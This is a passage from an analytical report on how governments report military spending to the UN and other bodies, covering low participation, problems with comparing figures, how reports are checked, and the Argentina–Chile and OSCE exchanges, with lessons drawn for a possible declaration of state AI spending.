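According to Ebo, 28 of the 32 states that sponsored or co-sponsored the resolution had reported by July 2025. Of the other 161 UN members, 34 had reported, or about one in five. Sponsors are not a random sample, and many of them are European states that would report anyway. Still, nearly all UN members accept this resolution when it comes up, but far fewer seem to care about it.

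Governments might also be tired of reporting. The Secretary-General asked states for information or views for 16 disarmament reports prepared in 2025, and 11 of these requests drew fewer than ten replies. A request for views on regional confidence-building measures got six, none from the 11 states that had sponsored it. Only the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which states report their arms imports and exports, received more replies (67) than UNMilEx. Fatigue may keep the numbers low, but it does not easily explain why reports to UNMilEx have increased by almost half since 2022.

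Ebo also remarked that states clearly value reports on new subjects. The first report on AI in the military domain drew 32 submissions, while annual requests mostly get replies from the same few states. An AI spending declaration could therefore draw many replies in its first year because the subject is new, then fewer in later years.

Whether a government reports may also depend on what it gets in return. UNODA and SIPRI observed that many states which do not report to the UN are more willing to give military spending figures to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, which lend to governments. For 28 states, SIPRI had to rely on the IMF and similar secondary sources for some of the years from 2007 to 2009. The 2010 study raises two possible reasons but tests neither: these institutions treat the figures as a financial matter rather than a military one, and reporting to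 them may bring direct budgetary benefits. The second reason seems stronger, because a finance ministry that wants a loan has a reason to answer the lender's questions, while a foreign ministry loses nothing by skipping the UN form. If so, more governments would report under an AI declaration when something they want, such as access to shared computing facilities, depends on it.

The board that advises the Secretary-General on disarmament gives a related explanation in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026). It finds that confidence-building measures tend to lose participants when they stand alone, and lists UNMilEx as an example. It says the Register of Conventional Arms, by contrast, has kept its value partly through links with the Arms Trade Treaty, whose members must report similar information. This explanation has some merit, but in 2025 the Register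 received only five more reports than UNMilEx. The board adds that measures linked to an agreement weaken when states abandon the agreement.

All of these explanations rest on outside observation. UNODA's *National submissions to the United Nations Report on Military Expenditures (MilEx)* (2025) offered to print governments' own reasons for not reporting, up to 400 words each, in an annex to the Secretary-General's report. The table of contents of the July 2025 report lists no annex. In 2010, UNODA and SIPRI called for a field survey of how individual governments prepare military budgets and what stops them from reporting. Until someone carries out that survey, the best guess is that governments don't report because it is a low priority for them, and that lack of capacity is also an important reason in Africa.

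### What the UN has tried

In April 1998 the UN's disarmament department met with the IMF, the World Bank, NATO and other organizations to discuss how to get more states to report. They recommended asking states what kept them from reporting, making the system better known, offering incentives, removing technical difficulties and working more closely with other reporting systems. Most of the work since then has dealt with the technical difficulties, and the UN has done the least about incentives.

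The simplified form came out of regional workshops where officials discussed the burden of the detailed one. Reporting peaked in 2002, the year the simplified form was introduced, but the number of reports had already risen to 61 in 2001. In the years that followed, only 12 per cent of reports used the simplified form alone. UNODA and SIPRI found it difficult to conclude that the form had achieved a breakthrough, and noted that reporting from Africa, Asia and Latin America remained low.

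Later records suggest that the simplified form has been used mainly by governments that were already taking part. Of the 23 states that filed it in 2025, all but Bangladesh and the Republic of Korea had reported at least once before 2001. Brazil had done so 10 times, Türkiye 13 times and Sweden 15 times. The form may have kept some governments from dropping out, but it also let experienced reporters give less detail and brought in few new ones.

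Online filing has become normal, but the number of reports has not risen to match. According to United Nations figures from 2019, the share of reporting states that used the online tool rose from 49 per cent in 2014 to 82 per cent in 2018. Participation at the time was close to its lowest point this century. The tool saves work for governments that have decided to report, but it does not seem to influence that decision.

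In September 2022, SIPRI published a guide and completed sample forms, which are the most direct test of the explanation that states do not report because they lack the capacity. An official could check a sample against the national budget and file something very close to it, although SIPRI did not mean the samples to replace official submissions. The number of reports rose from 45 to 64 in the next reporting cycle and has stayed near 60 since. This is the most encouraging result of any remedy so far, although nobody has shown that the guide caused it.

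Bangladesh, which had a sample, has since reported, but Benin and Bolivia, which also had samples, were not on the July list in 2024 or 2025. If the work of preparing a report were the main obstacle, the samples should have helped most in Africa, where reporting was lowest, but they led to almost no reports there. The yearly training sessions show no clear effect either. More than 60 representatives attended in 2024 and more than 40 in 2025, yet there were more reports in 2025.

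Government experts have reviewed the system twice. For the first review, in 2010 and 2011, UNODA and SIPRI suggested nine matters to consider. Two are now part of the system. The Assembly asks each state to name a national point of contact, and it has recommended periodic reviews. The current detailed form also lacks the separate columns for paramilitary forces and civil defence, whose usefulness the 2010 study had questioned, although Belarus was still using a version with both columns in 2024. More ambitious ideas have not been added to the forms. Governments still report only on a past year, not on their current plans, and there is no heading for security sector reform, which might have given developing countries a reason to take part.

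The second review, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to Review the Operation and Further Development* (2017), appeared in the same month that the Secretary-General published reports from just 41 governments. The General Assembly responded with a resolution noting, as it had before, that broader participation would make the system more valuable. The annual number of reports stayed in the forties for the next few years. Participation did not recover after either review. It recovered in 2023, following SIPRI's guide rather than a change in the rules.

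### Would an obligation help?

UNMilEx is voluntary, so an obvious way to increase reporting is to make it compulsory. The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons, offers a comparison because its members must report their arms exports and imports by 31 May each year. *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026) gives the treaty secretariat's figures as of August 2026.

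| Treaty reports | For 2015 | For 2024 | For 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports due | 61 | 113 | 115 |
| Received by August 2026 | 87% | 69% | 61% |
| Submitted on time | 49% | 44% | 41% |
| Not made public | 8% | 31% | 30% |

The decline looks steeper than it is because governments have had ten years to send in their late reports for 2015 and only a few months for 2025. By the first annual conference after each reporting year, 72 per cent of the reports for 2015 and 61 per cent of those for 2025 had arrived, with a low of 54 per cent in between. The on-time rate has fluctuated, with 50 per cent of reports on time for 2018 and 35 per cent for 2022. Newer members may account for much of the fall in the overall rate. Between 2015 and 2024, the number of reports due grew by 52 and the number received by only 25.

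An obligation seems to help, since the treaty's reporting rate of 61 per cent is well above the third of UN members that report their military spending. But states choose to join the treaty, and those willing to accept a reporting duty are presumably more willing to report. The numbers of reports are close, because the treaty has 118 members while UNMilEx is open to all 193 UN members. The treaty received 70 reports for 2025, and UNMilEx received 66 in its 2025 cycle.

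The treaty's members can also keep their reports from the public, and more of them now do. They withheld 30 per cent of their reports for 2025, leaving about 49 public, fewer than the voluntary system publishes. With a compulsory AI declaration, more governments could likewise file, but more of them could also do so confidentially. The confidentiality would matter less if rival governments could still read the reports, since they are the ones who need reassurance.

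## Why the reported figures are hard to compare

Two governments can both report their military spending honestly and still produce figures that aren't comparable. They may count different things, as when one includes soldiers' pensions and the other doesn't. Their figures also come in different units, because countries report to UNMilEx in their own currency at that year's prices, so anyone comparing yen with euros has to choose a conversion method. Converting the currency can't correct for omitted pensions, so it makes sense to look at what the figures include before looking at currency.

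The UN deliberately accepts much of this inconsistency. Wezeman and colleagues write that comparable reports are desirable but that participation has priority. A stricter rule might improve the figures from governments able to follow it, but it would probably keep some others from reporting.

### Sorting by purpose or by ministry

UNMilEx sorts spending by purpose, while many national budgets sort it by ministry. The two methods give different totals whenever one ministry pays for another's work. For example, the United States gave Israel 3.8 billion dollars of military aid in 2025. According to SIPRI, most of this money comes from the State Department's budget, so a total for the Department of Defense alone would not include it.

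A defence ministry can also pay for things that have little to do with war. Uruguay's government left the directorate of civil aviation and airport infrastructure out of its report for 2024. Someone who copied the defence ministry's total from the national budget might have counted air traffic control as military spending.

Asking every government to sort spending by purpose does not fully solve the problem, because some spending has more than one purpose. A military pension, for example, is both a defence cost and social welfare. According to the United Nations study of 2010, functional budgets may put military pensions under welfare and paramilitary forces under law and order. Two governments can use the same classification and still disagree about what belongs under defence. Computing for AI would be harder to sort, since the same machines can train a model for the health service one month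 and for the air force the next.

### What governments most often leave out

For the 2010 study, SIPRI compared governments' reports to the UN with other sources, including its own data. It found that military pensions were the most common omission, followed by spending on support, administration and command, and on paramilitary forces. Many states do report these items, so the omissions distort comparisons between countries.

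Pensions can make a large difference. These are the shares of total spending that some governments entered under military pensions for 2024, calculated from their forms in the UN General Assembly document of July 2025:

| Country | Military pensions as a share of reported spending |
|---|---|
| Argentina | 39% |
| Italy | 19% |
| Bulgaria | 18% |
| Greece | 17% |
| Germany | 10% |
| Netherlands | 7% |
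| Japan | 4% |
| Latvia | 1.5% |

Montenegro left out pensions, explaining that they are not part of its military budget. Uruguay also stated that it had left out its armed forces' pension service. France, Finland and Switzerland left the pensions row blank without explanation. If France spends about the same share on military pensions as Italy does, its reported total of 47.2 billion euros is roughly 11 billion too low.

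An entry in the pensions row can also mislead. New Zealand entered NZ$154 million there, but explained that the money is support for veterans under a 2014 law. SIPRI does not count veterans' benefits as military spending, because it treats them as a cost of past military activity.

The gaps in support and administration are harder to see. Ireland's figures exclude the civil servants in its Department of Defence, and Uruguay's exclude the armed forces' health service and a general services directorate. Both governments mentioned these exclusions in their remarks, so readers know that something is missing but not how much.

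Deciding which paramilitary forces count as military is difficult. Belarus put 24 per cent of its 2024 spending in the paramilitary column of its older form and remarked that the column includes transport troops. France, which has a large gendarmerie, entered only 7 million euros under "other military forces" and added no remark, so a reader cannot tell whether its total includes the gendarmerie.

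UNMilEx lets governments decide whether to count police and interior ministry troops, while SIPRI counts those that are trained and equipped for military operations. NATO (2026) has a narrower rule, under which members may count only the share of these forces that has military training and equipment, can serve under military command, and could realistically deploy abroad. A heavily armed border guard that never leaves the country could therefore count as military for SIPRI but not for NATO.

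### Research, special funds and military aid

Some military spending is missing from the reported figures because governments mix it with civilian spending. The United Nations study gives the example of a government that pays for military research from its general science budget without separating military from civil projects. The study does not name a country, and such cases are hard for outsiders to document because a combined budget line contains no separate military figure.

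NATO allows its members to count the military part of a mixed research programme only if they can identify or estimate it, so two governments with identical programmes may report different amounts if one keeps better records. Mixed programmes would probably be the norm in AI, since universities and civilian research agencies do much of the publicly funded work.

Off-budget spending, which does not pass through the published state budget, also makes the figures hard to compare. SIPRI reports that Iran pays for parts of its drone and missile programmes this way, often with oil revenue. Iran's official budget for 2025 shows large increases for some arms producers, including 50 per cent more for a maker of military aircraft and drones. But SIPRI thinks the budgeted sums are probably only a small part of what Iran spends on weapons. The published budget may therefore be a fair guide to whether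 spending is rising or falling, but not to how much Iran spends.

Some governments openly keep part of their military spending outside the main budget. Germany, for example, has made more use of off-budget mechanisms to get around its limits on government debt. In Türkiye, a special fund for the arms industry made up 22 per cent of military spending in 2025, by SIPRI's count. The UN asks governments to include such funds in their reports, but Türkiye's form for 2024 has no remarks, so a reader cannot tell whether its figures include the fund.

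Armed forces may also have income of their own. Montenegro reported 111.4 million euros in its table. In its remarks, it said it had approved using additional money from selling arms and military equipment to support the defence budget, but it did not say how much.

Military aid can be counted twice, once as the donor's spending and once as the recipient's. UNMilEx and SIPRI both assign it to the donor. For Ukraine, however, SIPRI leaves out the estimated value of equipment donated from stocks and counts the cost of replacing it when the donor buys new equipment. NATO members may count aid to a partner country outside the alliance only if it goes through approved NATO trust funds.

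Governments also use the UN form's column for military assistance in different ways. The Netherlands entered 2.9 billion euros there for 2024, or 15 per cent of its total, which it said was for missions under European Union, NATO and UN mandates. Germany entered 0.9 million euros in the same column, although it was one of Ukraine's largest donors, so these figures can't be used to compare how much military assistance the two countries gave.

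Counting aid as the donor's spending can also mislead readers about the donor's own forces. SIPRI found that United States military spending fell by 7.5 per cent in real terms in 2025, mainly because it approved no new financial military aid for Ukraine through the defence department. A rival government looking only at the total might conclude that the United States was cutting its own forces, when it was still investing in new submarines and nuclear weapons.

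### Plans, payments and fiscal years

The UN asks states to report what they spent, but Japan reported budgeted sums for 2024 "for technical reasons". Honduras cited a 2023 decree as the source of its 2024 figure, so it presumably also reported planned spending. Ireland reported actual spending but warned that its 2024 figures were not final.

The gap between planned and actual spending can be much larger for a single programme than it was for Czechia's whole defence ministry. After India's conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, the Indian government raised its capital spending on military aircraft to 50 per cent above the original budget. Congress gave the US defence department 127 billion dollars for support to Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, but the department had paid out only 65.1 billion by the end of 2025. A total based on the announcements would have been almost twice the amount spent.

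Governments also use different accounting methods. Some record the whole price of a ship when they pay for it, while others spread the cost over the ship's life as depreciation. New Zealand removed depreciation and its government's charge for the use of capital from its UN figures. This brings the figures closer to what the UN wants, but most governments do not explain how they treat these costs.

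Fiscal years differ as well. Bangladesh's and New Zealand's run from July to June, while most governments reported spending for the calendar year. The difference hardly matters when spending is steady, but it does when spending grows quickly. German military spending grew by 24 per cent in real terms in 2025, and at that rate, moving the reporting period by six months changes the figure by about 11 per cent. If an AI programme's budget doubled every year, the same shift would change it by 41 per cent. A declaration of AI spending would therefore need exact start and end dates, or perhaps quarterly figures.

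### Exchange rates and purchasing power

Even if two governments counted exactly the same things, someone would still have to convert their figures into one currency. There are two common ways of doing this:

- **Exchange rate:** dollars = local spending ÷ units of local currency that trade for one dollar
- **Purchasing power parity (PPP):** dollars = local spending ÷ units of local currency that buy at home what one dollar buys in the United States

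Suppose a government spends 100 billion units of its currency on its armed forces. If a dollar trades for 10 units, the budget is worth 10 billion dollars at the exchange rate. But if prices in the country are low, so that 5 units buy what a dollar buys in the United States, the same budget is worth 20 billion dollars at purchasing power parity (PPP).

The exchange rate is a good guide to what the government could buy abroad but not to what it can buy at home, and it also moves for reasons unrelated to defence. If the currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, the budget shrinks by a fifth in dollars, even though soldiers' pay in local currency hasn't changed.

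Purchasing power parity (PPP) is better suited to domestic purchases, but the usual PPP rate is an average for the whole economy. It reflects the prices of everything people and governments buy, including food, housing and haircuts. Armed forces buy a very different mix, so the average can be too high or too low for them.

If the same government spent its whole budget on imported fighter aircraft, it would have to pay the seller in dollars. Its 100 billion units would buy 10 billion dollars' worth of aircraft, so the PPP figure of 20 billion would be double the aircraft's value.

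Now suppose that the government spends half the budget on imported aircraft and half on soldiers. Wages usually differ more between rich and poor countries than the prices of goods do. If a soldier who would cost 100,000 dollars a year in the United States costs 250,000 units here, 2.5 units buy as much of a soldier's labor as a dollar does there. The aircraft are then worth 5 billion dollars and the soldiers 20 billion, for a total of 25 billion, so this time the PPP figure of 20 billion is too low.

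To correct for this, a statistician would need a separate PPP rate for military goods and services. That is difficult, because it requires a judgement about when two soldiers or two tanks are equivalent. The figure of 25 billion dollars assumes that a soldier in one army is worth as much as a soldier in the other, whatever their training. (Imported AI chips resemble the aircraft in this example more than the soldiers.)

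Conscription also makes the figures harder to compare, because governments can pay conscripts much less than they would earn elsewhere. To help adjust for this, the early UN form asked what conscripts would probably have earned in civilian jobs. In a United Nations report of October 1982, Austria put the figure at about 4 billion schillings for 33,500 person-years of service, or roughly 120,000 schillings per person-year.

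SIPRI and NATO avoid these problems by using market exchange rates. This makes their dollar figures easier to reproduce, but it probably understates what countries with low wages and large domestic arms industries get for their money. For example, SIPRI's estimate of 336 billion dollars for China in 2025 would be higher at PPP rates.

### Removing inflation

A government that compares a rival's spending over several years also has to remove the effect of rising prices:

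- **Real spending** = spending in current prices × (price index in the base year ÷ price index in the year of spending)

SIPRI reports, for example, that Iranian military spending fell by 5.6 per cent in real terms in 2025, while inflation was 42 per cent. Spending in rials must therefore have risen by about 34 per cent (1.42 × 0.944 ≈ 1.34). Someone who saw only the rial figures might think that Iran was rapidly building up its forces.

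But 42 per cent is the general inflation rate, and the prices the Iranian armed forces pay may have risen more slowly or more quickly. If military prices rose by only 30 per cent, which is plausible, real spending rose by about 3 per cent instead of falling.

A military price index is hard to construct because weapons change. If a new fighter costs twice as much as the old one, part of the increase is inflation and part is the price of a better aircraft. Statisticians face the same problem with cars and computers, but those have many buyers and published prices. A fighter may have only one or two buyers, and they may keep the contract secret.

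### The UN studies of 1982 and 1985

The UN's budget experts knew about these problems and tried to solve them. The form that governments used in the early 1980s included a question about whether a military price index was available. Governments that considered their exchange rate unsuitable were also invited to suggest other ways of comparing their spending.

In 1982 a group of experts submitted a study on refining the reports and comparing the figures. According to the 2010 UN study, the group recommended that the UN develop purchasing power parities and price indexes for each country's military sector. The group also recognized that a system for verifying the figures might be necessary, but it proposed no substantial changes to the form.

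The Secretary-General took a similar view in his report to the General Assembly that October. He wrote that military price indexes would make comparisons in real terms possible, and that military PPPs would improve comparisons between countries. The Assembly had asked him to consider making the military figures part of the UN's regular statistics, and he thought this required more work on both the indexes and the PPPs. He had little data, since only 20 countries had replied that year and only 17 of them had completed the table.

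A second UN report, published in 1985, covered how to construct the indexes and parities. According to the 2010 study, it improved the basis for future negotiations on military budgets. But those negotiations never took place, and the UN did not make the indexes or parities part of its reporting system. None of the 62 reports in the July 2025 document includes a military price index.

Once the purpose of reporting changed from budget cuts to reassurance, governments had much less reason to make their figures comparable or provide the price data this required. The problem remained, and Argentina and Chile later agreed on a common method for comparing their military budgets.

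This suggests that AI declarations should leave out currency conversion. Governments could report spending in their own currency and state what they bought, and outside researchers could then publish several conversions. A single official dollar figure would hide the choice of conversion method, which doubled the result in the example above.

### Germany's total in three sets of figures

Because Germany's form for 2024 is so full, the country is a good test of how far different sources agree.

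SIPRI's latest fact sheet does not give a 2024 total for Germany, but one can estimate it from the 2025 figure of 114 billion dollars, which is 24 per cent more than in 2024 in real terms. At the average 2025 exchange rate of about 1.13 dollars to the euro, that is 101 billion euros. Dividing by 1.24 to remove the real growth gives about 81 billion, and removing inflation of about 2 per cent gives roughly 80 billion euros for 2024.

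The nearest comparison for NATO's figure is with 2025. *124.7 billion euros* (2026), an article on the German information site deutschland.de, gives the total from NATO's July 2026 update and reports that Germany's spending will rise by about a quarter this year.

| Source | Year | Germany's military spending, in billions of euros |
|---|---|---|
| UNMilEx, total in the table | 2024 | 70.1 |
| UNMilEx, with the sum in the remarks | 2024 | 70.4 |
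| SIPRI, calculated from its 2025 figure | 2024 | about 80 |
| SIPRI, converted from dollars | 2025 | about 101 |
| NATO, July 2026 | 2025 | 99.3 |

SIPRI's figure for Germany's military spending in 2024 is about 10 billion euros higher than the one Germany gave the UN. Pensions cannot explain the difference, because Germany's report to the UN included 7.3 billion euros for them. The UN form also covers research.

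The most likely explanation is military aid to Ukraine. SIPRI counts much of this aid as German spending, but Germany entered almost nothing in the UN form's column for military assistance. Some of the aid could be in other columns, for example as purchases to replace equipment the ministry had given away. SIPRI also counts military space activities, which the UN forms have no entry for, and the 80 billion figure could be off by about a billion. Germany's remarks do not list the budget lines behind its figures, so an outsider cannot fully reconcile the two totals.

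The same calculation for France gives a SIPRI figure of about 59 billion euros for 2024, compared with 47.2 billion on the French form. France left the pensions row blank, which could account for most of the gap.

SIPRI's and NATO's figures for German military spending in 2025 are within 2 per cent of each other, although SIPRI includes much of the aid to Ukraine and NATO's rules exclude most direct aid to partner countries. NATO also counts some things that SIPRI leaves out, such as the cost of destroying old weapons. The figures may be close partly by coincidence, because different omissions cancel out.

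In March 2026 the German broadcaster DW reported NATO's figure for Germany's 2025 defence spending as 2.4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). By July, NATO's figure was 2.22 per cent. This change is larger than the difference between NATO's July figure and SIPRI's figure of 2.3 per cent.

### How many NATO members spent 2 per cent

In 2014, NATO members agreed to aim to spend at least 2 per cent of GDP on defence. On 26 March 2026, NATO (2026) announced that all 32 members had reported meeting this target for 2025, for the first time. A month later, SIPRI counted only 23 members that had met it.

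NATO's claim about "all" members applied to only 31 countries, because Iceland has no armed forces and is exempt from the target, as Euronews (2025) reported. Iceland filed a nil report with the UN for 2024.

Part of the disagreement disappeared in July, when NATO revised its 2025 figures to reflect what governments had spent rather than what they had planned to spend. ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), an analysis by an Estonian defence research centre, shows Czechia (1.86 per cent), Slovenia (1.57) and Albania (1.48) falling below the 2 per cent target. That leaves 28 members at or above it.

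| Count for 2025 | Members at 2 per cent or more |
|---|---|
| NATO, March 2026 | 31, plus Iceland, which is exempt |
| SIPRI, April 2026 | 23 |
| NATO's revised figures, July 2026 | 28 |

Czechia illustrates the difference between planned and actual spending. In April SIPRI had put its spending at 1.8 per cent of GDP, and NATO's revised figure is close to that. The earlier disagreement was mostly about whether the government would spend what it had planned.

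The other disagreements are harder to explain. SIPRI puts Italy and Türkiye at 1.9 per cent and Canada at 1.6 per cent, but NATO counts all three as meeting the target. SIPRI reports that NATO's figure for Canada was 5.0 billion dollars higher than its own, and that NATO did not disclose what the extra money was for. Adding 5.0 billion to SIPRI's figure of 37.5 billion raises Canada to only about 1.8 per cent of the GDP that SIPRI uses. A broader definition of military spending therefore does not fully explain the difference, and the two organizations may also be using different estimates of Canada's GDP.

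A count of countries above a threshold exaggerates small differences. According to ICDS, 12 members only just exceeded 2 per cent in NATO's revised figures. Including or excluding one pension fund or coast guard could change the result for any of them. The totals better show how far SIPRI and NATO disagree, but NATO does not publish the breakdown outsiders would need to check them.

The next target will be harder to check. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, with at least 3.5 per cent for core defence and up to 1.5 per cent for a broader category that includes protecting infrastructure, defending networks and innovation. SIPRI warns that NATO has given little guidance on what counts towards the broader category, and that governments may relabel civilian projects as military to reach the target. In 2025 Italy reportedly tried to count the cost of a bridge to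 Sicily towards it.

AI could easily end up in this category, since governments can describe a national computing centre as innovation, network defence or industrial policy. They have a reason to count the centre if they are trying to meet a spending target, and to leave it out if they are trying to stay under a ceiling. Governments that declare AI spending only to reassure others would have less reason to adjust the figure in either direction.

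## How reports are checked, and what smaller groups of states do

The UN publishes the military spending figures that governments send it but does not verify them. The General Assembly document of July 2025 reproduces the replies and does not mention anyone comparing them with national budgets or asking governments about odd figures.

The experts who reviewed the system in 1982 recognized that verification might be necessary. They were preparing for negotiated cuts, and a state under an agreed limit has a reason to understate its budget. The case for a verifier became much weaker once cuts were no longer in prospect. The subject came up again in 2007, when the governments sponsoring the resolution asked for an expert review and noted that the system had no user-friendly way to compare and assess the figures. According to UNODA, the experts who met in 2010 and 2011 worked on updating and simplifying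 the form and did not address this problem.

UNODA could check the arithmetic in the forms even if it otherwise leaves the figures alone. There is a reasonable argument for leaving them alone, since filing is voluntary, a government that gets awkward questions can stop filing, and UNODA would be questioning the member states it works for. But the July 2025 document contains mistakes that a spreadsheet would have caught. Albania's form has a dash for air force procurement and construction, although the other cells imply 3.2 billion leks, or 9 per cent of the country's military spending. Australia's form has a dash for air force personnel, although the lines below it add up to 5.1 billion Australian dollars. The grand totals are correct in both cases, so the damage is small. Either the governments or the UN's typesetters left out the numbers, and nobody restored them before printing.

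### Kuwait's nil report

On 17 March 2025 the UN received a nil report from Kuwait. Nil reports are meant for countries without armed forces, but Kuwait has an army, a navy and an air force, and SIPRI estimates that it spent 7.8 billion dollars on its military in 2024.

Kuwait's entry was still a nil report when the document came out on 22 July, four months after the entry arrived. The notes to the document mention late reports from earlier years, but no corrections. If Kuwait has since replaced the entry online, the old version may no longer be in the database.

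Kuwait's nil report is not evidence of a motive, because an official who picked the wrong form would produce the same entry as a government that meant to declare zero. Liberia, which has a small army, also filed a nil report that year, so two of the eight nil reports came from countries with armed forces.

The case does show that the UN publishes governments' submissions with little checking. Anyone who knows that Kuwait has a military could have caught this error without any knowledge of accounting, so it must be about the easiest in the system to detect. The UN still counted the report among its 62 replies, which added to that year's rise in participation.

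A false zero is also worse than a blank for anyone who uses the data. A researcher who adds up spending in the Gulf will notice that Saudi Arabia is missing, but may well mistake Kuwait's zero for its actual spending. The document has no usable number for any of the six Gulf monarchies. Qatar sent a paragraph of text, and Bahrain, Oman, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had sent nothing by July.

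The staff of an AI register would need permission to query a doubtful nil report, even if they could only ask the state to confirm it and publish its answer.

### How outsiders check a figure

The UN does not check the reports, so that work is left to researchers and other governments. The easiest check is whether the report itself makes sense. The figures in Bangladesh's form for fiscal year 2024, for example, add up exactly, but the navy's share is only 0.7 per cent of military spending, about a fortieth of the air force's. That is roughly 10 million dollars, which seems far too little for a navy with frigates and two submarines. Most naval costs may be in the army's column. Readers cannot confirm this from the form, but they can use it to work out what to ask.

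A single spending total is much harder to check than a detailed breakdown. The 2010 United Nations study noted that a single figure does not show the nature or purpose of the spending and gives readers no way to assess its reliability.

The next step is to compare the report with the national budget. This can catch the omissions described earlier, such as pensions that another ministry pays. It is less useful for detecting dishonesty, because the same officials often produce both documents. If a finance ministry leaves a secret weapons fund out of the budget and then copies the budget onto the UN form, the two will agree.

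Figures for earlier years are a useful check on a government's reporting. SIPRI's questionnaire asks each government for its current military budget and for what it spent in the previous three years. Spending for any one year therefore appears in four successive questionnaires, first as a plan and then three times as a result. A government that changes its definition, or revises a figure without saying so, will usually leave a break in the series. When SIPRI cannot have both, it prefers a series that is consistent over time to one that fits its own definition of military spending. This makes its figures more useful for spotting a build-up in one country than for ranking two countries.

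Finally, outsiders can compare a report with an independent estimate. SIPRI draws on budgets, central bank reports, statistics offices and international organizations, and for some opaque countries it relies on experts who read the budget lines in the original language. Such a comparison revealed the gap of about 10 billion euros between Germany's UN report and SIPRI's figure for 2024, which Germany had no obligation to explain.

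SIPRI's figures are also not fully independent, because it works from open sources that mostly come from governments. In 2010 it lacked the resources for research inside individual countries, and it had no figures at all for 13 states for 2007 to 2009. The 2010 study lists several kinds of military money that may never appear in published accounts, including income from army-run businesses and funds that officials divert from civilian budget lines. All of the checks above can miss this money. Outsiders have occasionally tried to estimate military spending from the forces themselves, and the long-standing gaps between official and estimated Soviet and Chinese budgets show how far apart a declaration and an estimate can be.

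Outside checking is good at finding mistakes, omissions and sudden changes, but bad at finding money that a government hides consistently. It also depends on figures collected over a long period, as SIPRI has done since the late 1960s. An AI register would need a similar body and several years of figures before anyone could recognize an unusual number.

### The method Argentina and Chile agreed on

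Two governments that want to understand each other's spending can do more than this. Argentina and Chile nearly went to war over three islands in 1978. By 1995 officials from their foreign and defence ministries were meeting regularly, and in July 1998 they took up the idea of measuring defence spending in the same way. They asked the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish) to design the method, and paid for the work themselves. The study ran from late 1999 to August 2001, and ECLAC published the results in *A common standardized methodology for the measurement of defence spending* (2001).

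In a joint paper of December 1999, the governments first defined defence as activities that safeguard national sovereignty and provide security against external threats, which excluded policing. They also agreed that everything in the budget of the defence ministry or the armed forces would count as defence, unless the country that wanted to exclude an item could show that the item had another purpose.

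A government can omit a force from the UNMilEx form without saying so, but under the rule that Argentina and Chile adopted, an item stays in unless it is explicitly excluded. Chile's defence ministry, for instance, was also responsible for two police forces and a directorate of sport, which the study had to identify as non-defence. In Argentina, some military institutions came under the economy ministry, so the study had to take care not to miss them.

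According to ECLAC's *Metodología para la comparación de los gastos militares* (2005), a later report on extending the method to other countries, ECLAC then chose to count the cash each government had actually paid out during the year, rather than budgeted, committed or accrued amounts. Cash seemed to reflect the real economic and strategic effects best, and it made the data easier to verify, although Argentina had to do extra work to produce it.

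The method has three levels, each of which includes the one before:

- **G1 (basic):** the military spending of the defence ministry and the armed forces.
- **G2 (expanded):** G1 plus the net cost of military pensions.
- **G3 (total):** G2 plus items such as defence industries, research and development, and defence work by other public bodies.

These were the results, as yearly averages for 1996 to 1998 in millions of current dollars:

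| Level | Argentina | Share of GDP | Chile | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 2,270 | 0.79% | 1,293 | 1.79% |
| G2 | 3,152 | 1.10% | 1,916 | 2.65% |
| G3 | 3,191 | 1.11% | 1,921 | 2.66% |

The totals depend heavily on the level used. Pensions add 39 per cent to Argentina's basic figure and 48 per cent to Chile's. Someone who compared an Argentine total that includes pensions with a Chilean total that excludes them would conclude that Argentina spent 2.4 times as much as Chile. The ratio is about 1.7 at any level, provided both countries use the same one. Relative to the size of its economy, however, Chile spent more than twice as much as Argentina.

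The method had one large gap. A Chilean law reserved part of the revenue of Codelco, the state copper company, for buying weapons. Chile's defence white paper, *Libro de la Defensa Nacional de Chile* (2002), states that this money was in neither the defence ministry's budget nor the public accounts. ECLAC knew how much the law raised, an average of about 238 million dollars a year from 1996 to 1998, but it could not find out or estimate what the armed forces spent from it each year. The sum is equal to about an eighth of Chile's G3 total, and it paid for what a neighbour would most want to know about. Between 1997 and 2004, Chile bought submarines, ten F-16 fighters and four frigates for about 1.4 billion dollars. (It repealed the copper law in 2019.)

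In 2005, CEPAL reported that Argentina and Chile were still using the method and that in 2004 they had asked for a second study. That is decent evidence that the arrangement lasted for the first few years, but it doesn't cover the two decades since. In 2025, Argentina sent the UN the detailed form and Chile sent the short one.

The method worked less well for Peru and Chile, which agreed in July 2001 to attempt the same thing. In *Proceso de homologación de gastos militares entre Perú y Chile*, the Peruvian naval captain Andaluz Echevarría judges the results up to 2010 unsatisfactory and writes that neither ECLAC nor its method had made the copper spending transparent.

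ECLAC, the method's designer, has its headquarters in Santiago, Chile's capital. An Ecuadorian colonel, Alvarado Suarez (2004), writes in *La aplicación de una metodología estandarizada común* that this made Peru distrustful enough to want a second UN body involved. Peru had meanwhile proposed the method to Ecuador, with which it had fought a border war in 1995. The two delegations agreed that the method would not, among other things, limit spending, give anyone powers of audit or reveal strategic details. They also considered a fourth level that would remove what the armed forces spent on internal tasks such as fighting drug trafficking. Alvarado Suarez noticed that Peru was in much more of a hurry with Ecuador than with Chile, and thought it might be trying to build pressure for Chile to spend less.

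The accounting rules are easy enough to copy, but CEPAL warned that the constant support of both governments would be hard to repeat elsewhere. Both countries' foreign and defence ministries had helped set the tasks and reviewed the results as they came in.

### The Vienna Document exchange

A much larger group of states shares military budgets under the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE has 57 participating states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. The document dates from 1990 and was last updated in 2011. According to the German Federal Foreign Office, it commits participating states to share information every year on their armed forces, main weapon systems, budgets and military planning.

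OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*, written when an earlier version of the *Vienna Document* was in force, reports that officials gathered in Vienna each December to exchange data on troops and equipment, and that their governments sent information on defence plans and budgets at other times of the year. The budget exchange belongs to Chapter II, the document's only chapter not limited to forces in Europe and Central Asia. A government's plans and budget should therefore cover all its forces, whether in Germany, Siberia or California.

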